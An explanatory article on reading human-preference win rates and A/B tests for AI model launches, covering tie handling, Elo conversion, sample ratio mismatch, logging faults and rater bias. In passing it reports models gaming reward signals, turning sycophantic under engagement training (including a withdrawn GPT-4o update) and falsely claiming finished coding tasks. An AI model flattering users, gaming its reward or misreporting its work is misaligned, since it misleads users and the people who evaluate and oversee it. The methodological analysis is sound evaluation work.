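# Judging human-preference win rates with the methods of online experimentation

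## What a preference win rate and an online experiment measure

A human-preference win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer one AI model's answer to another's. Developers of chat assistants use it to judge whether a new version improves on the last one, and often publish it as evidence of progress. They can also judge a new version with an online experiment, or A/B test, in which they give it to some users, picked at random, and check whether those users behave differently from users who still have the old one. Either method yields a single number that is easy to report but also easy to misread. Web companies have spent more than twenty years learning how A/B tests can produce misleading results.

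### Post-training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the post-training steps for ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

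People cannot score every answer by hand, so developers train a reward model to predict human judgements. Usually, annotators see two answers and choose one. The reward model learns to score each answer so that the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, to train Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also trained reward models for helpfulness and safety on pairs of answers, but added a third that was not trained on pairs. It learned from users of the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a user will leave a heart emoji on an answer.

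A model that has gone through such training ought to win preference comparisons, since the training more or less rewards winning them. A higher win rate is a sign that the training worked, but it doesn't establish that the training had the right objective.

### Win rates

Suppose judges compare a new model with an old one on 1,000 prompts and prefer the new model's answer 540 times. The win rate is 54%, where 50% would mean no preference either way.

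A win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose the new model wins 480 comparisons, loses 400 and ties 120. Counting each tie as half a win gives 54%. Dropping the ties gives 480 out of 880, or 54.5%. Counting only outright wins gives 48%, which is below half even though the new model won more often than it lost. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) counts ties as half a win in votes from Arena, a public website where users submit a prompt and choose between the answers of two anonymous models. It keeps "both bad" votes as a separate outcome.

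*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) explains that the judge may be a crowdworker, an expert or another language model. Developers also report how often their own reward model prefers the new version, but that figure deserves less trust. When Nie and colleagues compared each pre-launch version of their model with the one before, human judges gave win rates between 50.2% and 52.5%. The reward model's win rates were all higher, between 53.6% and 57.6%, which is about what one would expect if the new versions had learned to produce responses that it scores highly.

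A win rate also measures how often a model wins, not by how much. A model could win 540 of 1,000 comparisons narrowly and lose the other 460 badly, or win all 1,000 because its opening line is slightly friendlier.

### A/B tests

In an A/B test, the developer randomly splits users into groups called arms. The control arm keeps the old version, the treatment arm gets the new one, and each user normally stays in the same arm on every visit. Because assignment is random, the arms should be alike in everything else, such as how keen or patient the users are and what they ask. If users' behaviour then differs between the arms by more than chance would explain, the new version is the likely cause.

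Without random assignment, this reasoning fails. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) textbook on online experiments, gives an example from Microsoft's Office 365. Subscribers who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel. This was because heavy users see more of both and also tend to stay, not because crashes make people loyal. Comparing people who chose to switch to a new AI model with people who did not can mislead in the same way.

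Developers usually report the result as a lift, the percentage change from control to treatment: 100 × (treatment ÷ control − 1). Han and colleagues compared three models whose training gave heart emojis no weight, a moderate weight or a heavy weight, with at least a million prompts per model. The moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the heavy weight by 28%. But only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart in the first place. At that base rate, a 28% lift means roughly 1.28 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. Nearly all messages received no heart whichever model was used, and the lift doesn't measure what users thought of those messages.

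Any such figure would have been somewhat different with a different sample. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If a team repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. For 540 wins in 1,000 independent comparisons without ties, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the 54% win rate, from 50.9% to 57.1%.

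A result is statistically significant when a test rejects the hypothesis that there is no difference. Usually this means the interval excludes the no-difference value, which is 50% for a win rate and zero for a lift. The 54% in the example is only just significant. When two versions are equally good, about one test in twenty will still come out significant at the 95% level, which *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes as common. A significant difference is not necessarily large or worth having.

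### Asking people and watching them

In a side-by-side comparison, a judge sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. In an A/B test, each user works on their own task with one model while the developer records what they do. The two methods therefore produce different kinds of evidence, even when they compare the same models.

Side-by-side comparison is good at detecting small differences. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so a hard question cannot count against only one of them. The test also needs no live product. But the situation is artificial, because ordinary users rarely see the answer they did not get. Paid judges are usually reading about somebody else's problem, and nearly all judges choose before anyone has acted on the advice.

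Long conversations are even harder to compare. Nie and colleagues had annotators chat with both models at once and choose between two replies at every turn. The conversation then continued from one of the two replies, picked at random regardless of the annotator's choice, so that neither model gained an advantage from the shared history. But neither model ever conducts a whole conversation, so the method could easily miss a tendency that builds up over twenty turns.

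An A/B test can detect some of that, because users keep using the same model for days. *SkillChain* (2026) reports both an A/B test and a side-by-side comparison for a shopping assistant that answers questions about images. In the A/B test, the new version raised the share of answers that users read in full by 4.98 percentage points, and a seven-day measure of how many users came back by 1.61 points. Annotators who did not know which version was which also preferred the new one in all five categories of request. It is reassuring that the two methods agree, and only the A/B test could measure the return rate. But the developer does not learn from users' behaviour why they act as they do. People may read to the end because an answer is good, or because the useful part is at the bottom.

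The two methods can also give conflicting results. The twelfth version of Meta's model won 70.7% of comparisons on real users' conversations, as judged by the reward model. In the A/B test, its engagement breadth, which reflects how many users were active and on how many days, rose by 0.05%. Engagement depth, the amount of activity among active users, fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had moved the model into a range where the reward model's scores were unreliable. Because the win rate came from a reward model, this case is weaker evidence about what human judges would have preferred.

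Neither a preference win rate nor an online experiment shows whether an answer is correct or complete unless somebody checks. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes two systems that a team entered in a public evaluation of AI research reports. In one batch, assessors preferred one system on 13 of 17 topics, although the other had scored higher on covering the required content. The assessors may have valued something that the scoring rubric left out, or they may have been swayed by presentation, and the two rankings don't show which.

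Researchers often label the two answers in a side-by-side comparison A and B, but that does not make the comparison an A/B test. In its live tests on small groups of users, OpenAI records thumbs up and down, usage patterns and side-by-side preferences. A statement that a model "did well in A/B tests" may therefore rest on any of these, so it helps to find out whether each person saw one model or two.

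### Alignment improvement

A model becomes better aligned when it behaves more in ways its users and designers would endorse on reflection. That includes being honest and avoiding harm to users and others.

The leading developers describe their aims in similar terms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that a user's reliance on the model is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but finished code may be a disservice to someone who has said they want to get better at programming. The document also warns that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest "to their long-term detriment".

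In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* revised the company's public description of intended behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that faults both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that makes the opposite error of privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but the user decides whether to send it. "On reflection" means that the preference worth measuring is the one people would hold after learning the relevant facts and thinking about them. A vote cast in a few seconds is a rough guide to that preference, but this does not entitle a developer to dismiss every preference it dislikes.

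User approval is still a guide to quality, because people generally want answers that are right, clear and useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness mostly went together.

Judges can reward only what they notice at the time. They may miss a confidently stated error, and they may enjoy being agreed with. Han and colleagues observed that users tend not to react warmly when a model refuses a request, even when refusing is right, and a reward model trained on heart reactions picked up the same bias. As they put more weight on hearts, the language model's tone became more "positive and bubbly" while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users, although the people who tried it in A/B tests had seemed to like it. People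 outside the conversation, such as the target of a scam that a model helps to write, do not get to judge the response.

How much a preference gain counts as evidence of better alignment depends on what else could have produced it. If a longer or warmer answer of the same quality would also have won 54% of the time, a 54% win rate is very weak evidence.

### Where the methods come from

Randomised experiments go back to the statistician Ronald Fisher's work at an English agricultural station in the 1920s. Web companies later adopted them on a large scale. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the firms that had invested heavily in them over two decades. Some also use side-by-side comparison. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, in 2023 it ran 16,871 experiments on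 live search traffic and 124,942 in which raters chose between two sets of results.

These companies kept testing partly because their own judgement was poor. At Amazon, a marketing executive forbade Greg Linden to continue working on recommendations based on a customer's shopping cart, fearing that they would distract people from paying. Linden tested the idea anyway, and it won by a wide margin. But Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, and that on heavily optimised products such as Bing and Google the success rate was 10–20% by some measures. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after launch showed gains, but those had already passed a round of internal tests, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

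Some parts of this experience carry over to AI models better than others. The statistics of random assignment are the same whether the treatment is a new headline or a new model. The case for guardrail metrics, which are measures that a change must not worsen even if it improves others, is also the same. Lessons about what users' behaviour means carry over less well, because a person who sends a chatbot ten more messages may be enjoying the conversation or may still be waiting for a usable answer. Post-training may also have already optimised a chat model for the same judgements that the test counts, a problem that does not arise with a new headline.

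## Establishing what a reported preference gain compares

A claim that people prefer a new model may rest on judgments by paid annotators, the product's own users, or visitors to a public website, or on scores that a reward model produced without any human judgment. The resulting figures are not interchangeable, even when each is reported as a percentage "preferred."

### Kinds of preference evidence

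Developers have the most control when they pay annotators to compare answers side by side, because they pick the prompts, decide what the annotators can see and tell them what to look for. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, used this method on an AI search feature at RedNote, a large Chinese content platform. In a blind comparison, experts judged answers to 1,000 queries. The result measures what those experts prefer under those instructions, which may differ from what RedNote's users want.

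Some products let users choose between two answers themselves, as OpenAI does in its live tests of ChatGPT. These users are judging answers to their own questions, but the choice interrupts what they are doing, and some will presumably click on either answer just to continue.

A reaction rate is the share of messages that receive a thumbs-up, a heart or something similar. Most people never react, so a higher rate can come from a small group of keen users while the developer learns very little about everyone else.

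Developers can also measure what people do next. A coding tool can record whether a programmer keeps the model's edit, and a search engine can record whether someone immediately searches again. Nie and colleagues counted a conversation with one of Meta's chat characters as continuing if the user replied within ten minutes. This evidence is easy to collect because nobody has to ask the user anything, and it covers people who would never press a feedback button. But a programmer may keep an edit because they haven't read it. Return visits are even less direct evidence, since people also come back out of habit or because a friend sent them a link.

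Public leaderboards such as Arena combine visitors' votes on many pairs of models into one rating per model. A model's developer chooses neither the prompts nor the judges, which makes the result harder to bias. But visitors may ask for things that the developer's own users rarely want.

A win rate predicted by a reward model contains no new human judgement, and running the model on another 100,000 prompts only reduces the statistical error.

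How much this matters depends on how well the reward model agrees with people, and on which answers. Wu and colleagues built a reward system from fixed rules and language-model judges, and calibrated it against experts. On 2,800 pairs of answers, it gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred about 86% of the time, counting equal scores as half. That is good agreement, but the pairs came from older versions of the model and from human writers. Wu and colleagues then trained the new model to produce answers that the system scores highly. Afterwards, the same system gave the new model 0.98 for avoiding hallucination (making things up), compared with 0.92 for the old one. Some of that gain may be real, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

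As a precaution, Nie and colleagues calculated win rates with two reward models, only one of which had guided the reinforcement learning. This should catch some cases in which the chat model has learned one reward model's quirks, but it would not catch a mistake that both reward models learned from the same human choices.

### What to find out about the comparison

A win rate means nothing without its baseline, so the baseline is the first thing to check. In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test in which expert graders compare AI models' work on office tasks with work by human professionals. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), graders in blind tests on 220 tasks rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professionals' 47.6% of the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking Challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* gives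 a figure of 83% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Both figures compare a model with human professionals, although in a list of launch results either could easily be mistaken for a gain over an older model.

The baseline includes the model's settings too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* notes that in one comparison, apparently GDPval, GPT-5.4 ran at "xhigh" reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at "heavy", a slightly lower level. Such a comparison measures the combined effect of the new model and the extra reasoning effort.

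Who the judges were and what they could see also matter. When RedNote's annotators scored answers to calibrate the reward system, one group saw only the query and the answer, while another also saw the system's reasoning and the sources it had cited. Wu and colleagues did this partly so that the second group could catch statements that read well but were false. Senior experts resolved disagreements between the groups. Judges in an ordinary side-by-side test usually see about as much as the first group did, so they will miss some of what the second group would find.

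The instruction can change the winner even when the judges and the answers stay the same, so a report that people preferred the new model is incomplete without the question they were answering. Nie and colleagues asked annotators which reply was more engaging. RedNote's experts considered factual consistency, safety, richness, conciseness and logic. GDPval's graders worked from detailed rubrics. A lively reply with one wrong date could easily win on engagement and lose on RedNote's criteria.

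A win rate also depends on which prompts are used. RedNote's experts judged 1,000 distinct queries, so a question that thousands of people ask every day carried no more weight than one that somebody asked once. That is a reasonable way to test breadth, but the win rate on live traffic could be higher or lower. If a developer selects prompts because an earlier model did badly on them, almost any replacement will look like an improvement, even one that does worse on everything else.

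Describing the amount of evidence takes more than one number. A thousand comparisons could come from five annotators or from a thousand. In a live test, the share of traffic is no substitute for the number of users and days. A judge who has read only one answer has not assessed a conversation, which matters if the claim is that the new model is better company or a better tutor.

### Converting the numbers

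Suppose a new model wins 40% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 30%. Developers could truthfully report any of four figures.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Reported figure | Same figure for two equally good models with 30% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count outright wins only | 40 | 40% | 35% |
| Count a tie as half a win | 40 + 15 | 55% | 50% |
| Drop ties | 40 ÷ 70 | 57% | 50% |
| Count "win or tie" | 40 + 30 | 70% | 65% |

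The last column matters because readers tend to compare any preference figure with 50%, which only works when the developer splits or drops ties. In a "win or tie" figure, two equally good models each score 50% plus half the tie rate. A model could therefore score 60% in this example and still be worse than its rival.

GDPval's headline figures count wins and ties together. A score of 83% means that the professional's work won outright in the other 17% of comparisons. If 30% of the comparisons were ties, the ordinary win rate, which counts each tie as half a win, would be 68%. With 10% ties, it would be 78%. Claude Opus 4.1's older score of 47.6% is easier to interpret because the professionals won outright 52.4% of the time, so the model was behind them however many ties there were.

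Leaderboard ratings need a formula. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a model that leads another by d points has an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with one point on the reward model's scale equal to about 174 Elo points. A lead of 35 Elo points gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.0875)), or about 55%. A 100-point lead gives 64% and a 200-point lead 76%. A 54% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 28 points. A new model can therefore move up several places on a crowded leaderboard while losing nearly half of its comparisons with the model it has overtaken.

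OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the launch post for that family of models, includes a table of ratings on GDPval-AA v2, a version of GDPval. GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,747.8 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,493.7, a gap of 254 points, which implies that Sol would win about 81% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 1,759.6, and its 12-point lead over Sol implies a win rate of just under 52%. The table does not show who or what did the judging, so the 81% can't be assumed to reflect human preference. Ratings are meaningful only relative to others on the same leaderboard, and the differences between them predict an average win rate over that leaderboard's mix of tasks.

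Relative lifts are misleading when the starting rate is very low or very high. The change in percentage points is the starting rate multiplied by the lift. Meta's 28% lift in heart reactions, from a rate of about 0.1%, was only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. If 60% of messages had already received a heart, the same increase would be a lift of less than 0.05%. When a developer gives a lift without the starting rate, readers can't calculate this change and don't know how many people had a different experience.

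### RedNote's test of an AI search model

Wu and colleagues tested their new model on real users as well as on experts. RedNote's AI search looks through users' posts and the web and writes an answer to a query. The production model had learned by imitating good answers. The new one was also trained this way first, then with reinforcement learning against the reward system described above. The baseline is RedNote's earlier model, so the test can't show whether people are better off with an AI answer than with an ordinary list of posts.

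The paper clearly describes how users were assigned to groups, and the method is sound in outline. A hash function turned each user ID into a number that looks random, and the remainder after dividing that number fixed the user's group for every visit. Each experimental group received 10% of live traffic, and all ran over the same period, so a holiday or a big news story would have affected every group. The paper doesn't give the number of users or the length of the test. Wu and colleagues report over 150 million daily page views, but one person can account for many of them.

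The main result is a 1.03% relative rise in the "valid consumption rate", the share of sessions in which the user stays on the answer for more than five seconds. The text gives no starting rate. If 60% of sessions had met the threshold before, the new rate would be about 60.6%, or 62 more sessions in every 10,000. If 10% had met it, there would be only about 10 more.

Wu and colleagues write that the 95% interval for this metric is typically within 0.1 percentage points either way, and that the gain is well above the noise. The gain is in relative per cent, so comparing it with the interval requires the starting rate. If the starting rate is 60%, the gain is about six times the margin. If it is just below 10%, the two are equal. The true rate is probably well above that, because five seconds is a low threshold, but readers have to assume this.

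Five seconds is also a short time in which to judge whether an answer is good. Wu and colleagues take the rise as a sign that users "find the synthesized answers helpful". But in one of their own examples, a user asked about bumps on a succulent's leaves. Both models diagnosed anthracnose, a fungal disease, but the old model called it bacterial and recommended an antibiotic treatment that would not work. A worried plant owner would probably have spent more than five seconds on either answer, so the metric would have counted both as successes.

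The second result is a 2.81% fall in how often users rephrased their query straight after seeing the answer. If they had rephrased 20% of queries before, they would now rephrase about 19.4%. This is somewhat better evidence, since people who rephrase a query usually didn't get what they wanted. But this measure still wouldn't detect the plant owner's problem, because the owner had no reason to search again until the treatment failed.

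RedNote checks separately for serious errors by having people audit a sample of answers every day. Wu and colleagues describe the rate of bad cases as minimal. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the new model makes fewer serious mistakes than the old one. The blind expert comparison is better evidence on this question, because factual consistency was among its criteria and the new model did clearly better than the alternatives.

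The evidence suggests that after reinforcement learning, experts preferred the answers and users were slightly less likely to leave quickly or search again. The behavioural gains are probably real but small. The evidence that the answers became more accurate comes mainly from the experts' judgements.

### Launch claims by Anthropic and OpenAI

Launch posts usually give much less detail. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* is typical. It reports that in early testing in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, users preferred the new model to Sonnet 4.5 "roughly 70% of the time" and to Opus 4.5, Anthropic's top model from a few months before, 59% of the time.

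The post does name the product and both baselines. The second baseline is useful because a win over a stronger model is harder to dismiss as a win over a weak predecessor. The two results are also consistent with each other. On the Elo scale, a 70% win rate over Sonnet 4.5 is a lead of about 147 points, and a 59% win rate over Opus 4.5 is a lead of about 63. Opus 4.5 would then be about 84 points ahead of Sonnet 4.5 and win 62% of comparisons between them, which is plausible for a flagship against a cheaper model. This is a weak check, though, because many flawed tests would also produce plausible numbers.

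Anthropic does not give the number of users or comparisons, the tasks, the question that users answered, or whether they knew which model they were using. It is also unclear whether "70% of the time" means that 70% of users preferred Sonnet 4.6 overall or that it won 70% of individual comparisons. In the second case, a few busy programmers might have supplied most of the comparisons. Anthropic also does not say how it handled ties. If a fifth of the responses were "no difference" and Anthropic dropped them, 70% would correspond to outright wins in 56% of all responses.

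The post attributes the result to developers with early access but doesn't explain how Anthropic chose them. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes early access for a different model, Opus 4.6, which a small group of customers tried on their own work for a few days before release. If Sonnet 4.6's testers were similar, they were well placed to judge code, but they may also have been more enthusiastic about new models than most users are.

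Anthropic adds that users reported fewer hallucinations and fewer false claims of success, where the model's output says a task is finished when it isn't. These would be valuable improvements, but users can report only the false claims they notice. Reports would also fall if false claims became harder to spot. Running the code and counting failures directly would show which had happened.

OpenAI made a narrower claim for GPT-5.4. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that human raters preferred the new model's presentations to GPT-5.2's 68.0% of the time on a set of evaluation prompts. The sentence gives the task, the baseline and the kind of judge, but not the number of prompts or raters. Those numbers can't be inferred from the decimal place, because 68.0% could be 680 wins out of 1,000 or 17 out of 25.

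OpenAI gives the raters' reasons, which many reports leave out. The raters liked the stronger aesthetics, greater visual variety and better use of generated images, all of which concern how the slides look. This is a real benefit for someone preparing a presentation, and OpenAI presents it as one. But the result is not evidence that the figures on the slides were more accurate or that the argument was easier to follow. Anyone who cites the 68% as evidence that GPT-5.4 is generally better, let alone better aligned, is relying on raters who don't seem to have been judging that.

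Some launch posts say a model is more pleasant to use but give evidence for a different claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) says ChatGPT's new default model makes everyday conversations "more useful and more enjoyable", but it reports no preference figure. Its main results are for accuracy, with 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. If the flagged conversations came mostly from the older model, they were selected because that model had failed on them, and any competent replacement would have shown some of the improvement.

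OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) follows the same pattern three months later. The company promises more focused answers and reports that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. This figure counts responses, whereas the May figures counted claims, so readers can't combine the two into a longer trend. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate either, so the error rate could have fallen, for example, from 10% to 3.2% or from 1% to 0.32%.

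The post also shows two models' answers to a question about cycling to the beach, calls Sol's "the stronger answer", and explains why. The reasons are sensible, but this is the developer's own opinion of one example it picked, so it adds almost no evidence about what users prefer. The accuracy figures are more informative, even without a starting rate, because reducing factual errors is valuable whether or not users notice.

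## Checking that the two models were compared fairly

Something other than quality may have favoured one of the models, even when a report says exactly which models a team compared. The logs may have missed some of the new model's failures, or its answers may just have been longer. It is best to check for such problems before looking at the result, since people who like a result are less inclined to look for faults in it.

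### A/A tests

In an A/A test, a team splits users into two groups as usual but gives both groups the same version. There is no difference to find, so about 5% of such tests should come out significant at the 95% confidence level. If 15% do, the results look more certain than they are, often because the analysis treats correlated observations as independent. If the same group keeps winning, the problem is more likely in how users are assigned or how data is logged.

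The other 95% of the tests are informative too. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the versions are the same. In A/A tests, about 20% of p-values should therefore fall below 0.2, and half below 0.5. Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* describes an easy way to check this with existing logs, by randomly splitting the same users a few hundred times. For one metric, all 200 splits gave a p-value of about 0.32 because a logging error had credited one user with over a million clicks. Whichever group got that user came out ahead by about one standard error, so the metric could hardly have detected a real improvement. Another metric counted something that only 15 users had done, and its 200 splits produced eight different p-values. Across about a dozen Microsoft products, 10–15% of a typical product's metrics failed the check.

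Counts of hearts or thumbs-up could easily have both faults, because few people react at all and a handful may react constantly. Capping the number of reactions per user fixes the problem of constant reactors. The only good fix for low participation is to use a metric that more people contribute to.

A team can test its judges in the same way, by asking them to compare two answers from one model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a similar test, in which researchers entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B on Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap implies a 52.4% win rate for the higher-scoring copy over the other. This doesn't show a fault in Arena, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But anyone who read the ranking without the margins would have concluded that one copy was better.

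Teams can also compare the two groups over a period before the test starts to see whether they already differed. Kohavi and colleagues (2012) describe a bug that gave one group of Bing users a very bad experience. Three months later, that group's behaviour had not fully recovered. If Bing had reused the group in another test, the leftover difference would have looked like an effect of the new version. To avoid this, teams can randomly reassign users for each test. The same problem could arise with a chatbot if an earlier, flawed model left its testers wary of the product.

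### Sample ratio mismatch

The next check is to count the users in each arm. A sample ratio mismatch is a split that differs from the planned one by more than chance explains. Suppose a team plans an even split and finds 502,000 users in the control arm and 498,000 in the treatment arm. It expected 500,000 in each, so the chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared deviations relative to the expected counts, is

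2,000² ÷ 500,000 + 2,000² ÷ 500,000 = 8 + 8 = 16.

The p-value is about 0.00006, so chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 16,000 tests. The ratio alone would not have shown this, because a split of 502 to 498 has the same ratio but a chi-squared of only 0.016, which is ordinary. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, the company's platform withholds a test's results if the p-value for the split is below 0.0005.

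Even 4,000 missing users in a million are reason to reject a test, because their absence can create a false lift. Suppose the new model was slow to answer, and these users gave up before the system counted them. Suppose also that 60% of users in the control arm return the next day, and that none of the 4,000 would have. Both arms then have 301,200 returning users, but the treatment arm has only 498,000 counted users, compared with 502,000 in the control arm, so its return rate is 60.5%. That is a lift of 0.8%, which would be highly significant with this many users, although the new model brought back no extra users. Without user counts, readers can't run this check on RedNote's 1.03% lift.

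Slow responses are a likely cause of mismatches in model tests, because a model that reasons before answering can take many seconds longer than its predecessor. *Taxonomy Of Causes*, part of an online guide to the problem, gives a hypothetical example in which search results take 300 milliseconds to load instead of 30. If the system counts users only after the results load, it misses more of the users with the slower version. Crashes can have the same effect if the app loses its logs when it fails. Refusals can too, if a safety filter stops the answer and the logging system records only completed answers. The statistics for the model that refuses more then leave out more of the users it disappointed. Counting every user when they are assigned to a model avoids most of these problems.

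A mismatch can also hide a real gain. MSN tested an image carousel with 16 slides instead of 12, and engagement seemed to fall. Some users had clicked through so many slides that a filter classified them as bots and removed them from the analysis. After the team fixed the filter, the results showed that the longer carousel had clearly increased engagement. A chatbot's filter for automated traffic could likewise remove the people who like a new model most.

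Microsoft found mismatches in about 6% of its tests, and LinkedIn used to find them in about 10% of the tests it analysed on a subset of users. Both companies had been fixing the causes for years, according to the same guide's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a team that has never checked may well have a higher rate.

Sometimes users were not randomly assigned. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) examines an advertising study by Biswas, Abell and Chacko that planned an even split between two ad designs. One design received 65,495 impressions and the other 83,331, because Google Ads picks the people it expects to click. A chat product that sends harder questions to a stronger model would produce a similarly unfair comparison, and the chi-squared test would not detect it if the counts happened to match the planned split.

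### Faults in measurement

An experiment can have the right users in each arm and still record their behaviour differently between the arms. In a well-known example from Kohavi and colleagues' 2012 paper, Microsoft added code that ran whenever someone clicked a search result, which slowed the page slightly. Users seemed to click more, even though delays usually put people off.

The delay let the server record more of the clicks that people were already making. When someone clicks a link, the browser sends the server a small message to record the click and then leaves the page. Chrome, Firefox and Safari often cancelled that message as they left, and Safari sometimes lost more than half. The delay gave the message more time to arrive. Internet Explorer did not cancel such messages, so analysts could check for this problem by comparing browsers. If the gain appears in every browser except Internet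 Explorer, the logging is probably responsible.

Phone apps have the same weakness. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a Skype test of a new way to deliver notifications. The new method kept the app awake for a few extra seconds, which gave it more time to upload its logs. Several measures of call quality then changed, although the test had nothing to do with calls. Comparing the app's record of an event with the server's own record shows how much log data each arm is losing.

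In a chatbot, a slower model may keep the page open longer, so more of its feedback clicks reach the server. Slowness distorts metrics with time thresholds even more easily. If a metric counts sessions longer than five seconds and the clock starts when the user submits a question, a model that takes three seconds longer to begin writing will have more of its sessions counted. A team can test for this by adding an artificial delay to the old model. If the metric improves, it is partly measuring the delay.

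### Who responds and who is counted

Ratings come from the minority of users who choose to give them, and that choice often depends on the model. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's chat characters often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that led to it. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A model could therefore get more thumbs-up by asking fewer clarifying questions and saying goodbye more warmly.

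A change in who leaves a rating can look like a change in satisfaction. Suppose each model handles 10,000 conversations and satisfies the user in 70% of them. With the old model, 2% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. That gives 140 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, or 70% positive, which matches the true satisfaction rate. The new model ends its answers with a friendly line that raises the share of satisfied users who rate to 3%, while dissatisfied users still rate at 2%. It gets 210 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, or 78% positive, even though it satisfies no more users than the old model.

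Reporting the response rate for each arm would at least show that something had changed. Asking a random sample of users is better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat app that periodically invites users to compare two answers. They can skip the comparison only before either answer appears, so the answers can't influence who takes part. The results still reflect the app's users, 89% of whom had a college degree.

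Averages over active users can also mislead when a model changes who is active. Suppose 100 active users send 10 messages each with the old model. With the new model, they still send 10 each, and another 20 people become active and send 2 each. Total messages rise from 1,000 to 1,040, but messages per active user fall from 10 to 8.7, though nobody sends fewer. Worse, a model that drives away its 20 least active users will seem to have made people more engaged.

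Meta's engagement depth is an average of this kind. It fell with the twelfth version, but new light users probably don't explain the fall, because breadth barely changed. If breadth had risen a lot, the fall would have been much harder to interpret. The safest denominator is everyone assigned to the arm, whether or not they used the product. If each arm in the example had 1,000 assigned users, messages per assigned user would rise from 1.00 to 1.04.

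The same reasoning applies to any denominator that the new version can change. When MSN moved a section higher up its homepage, the section's click-through rate fell by 40%. Clicks rose by 74%, but views of the section rose by 200%. Hearts per message could fall in the same way if a better model encouraged people to keep talking.

Splitting users by what they did during a test can show a gain in every group when there is none overall. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a Bing test in which visits per user rose both among people who had seen a certain kind of link and among people who hadn't, while the overall figure did not change. The new version showed the link to fewer people. Those who stopped seeing it were less active than the group they left and more active than the group they joined, so both averages rose. Comparing only "users who got a refusal" or "users with long conversations" carries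 the same risk, because the model affects which users are in these groups. Grouping people by what they did before the test avoids this problem.

### Position, length, formatting and speed

In a side-by-side comparison, an answer's appearance or position may influence the judge. Position is easier to deal with. If a team always puts the new model on the left and 8% of judges always pick the left answer, the new model will have a 54% win rate even if the two models are equally good. Randomising the sides removes this advantage, although careless judges will still pull the win rate towards 50%.

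People don't necessarily have much position bias. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Arena. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of the time, which is consistent with no position bias. Language models that act as judges can have different biases from people, so they may still favour one position.

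Length and formatting are harder to control for, because they differ between models and randomisation can't remove those differences. On Scale AI's app, answers 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text, lists, headings and a more varied vocabulary were all associated with winning.

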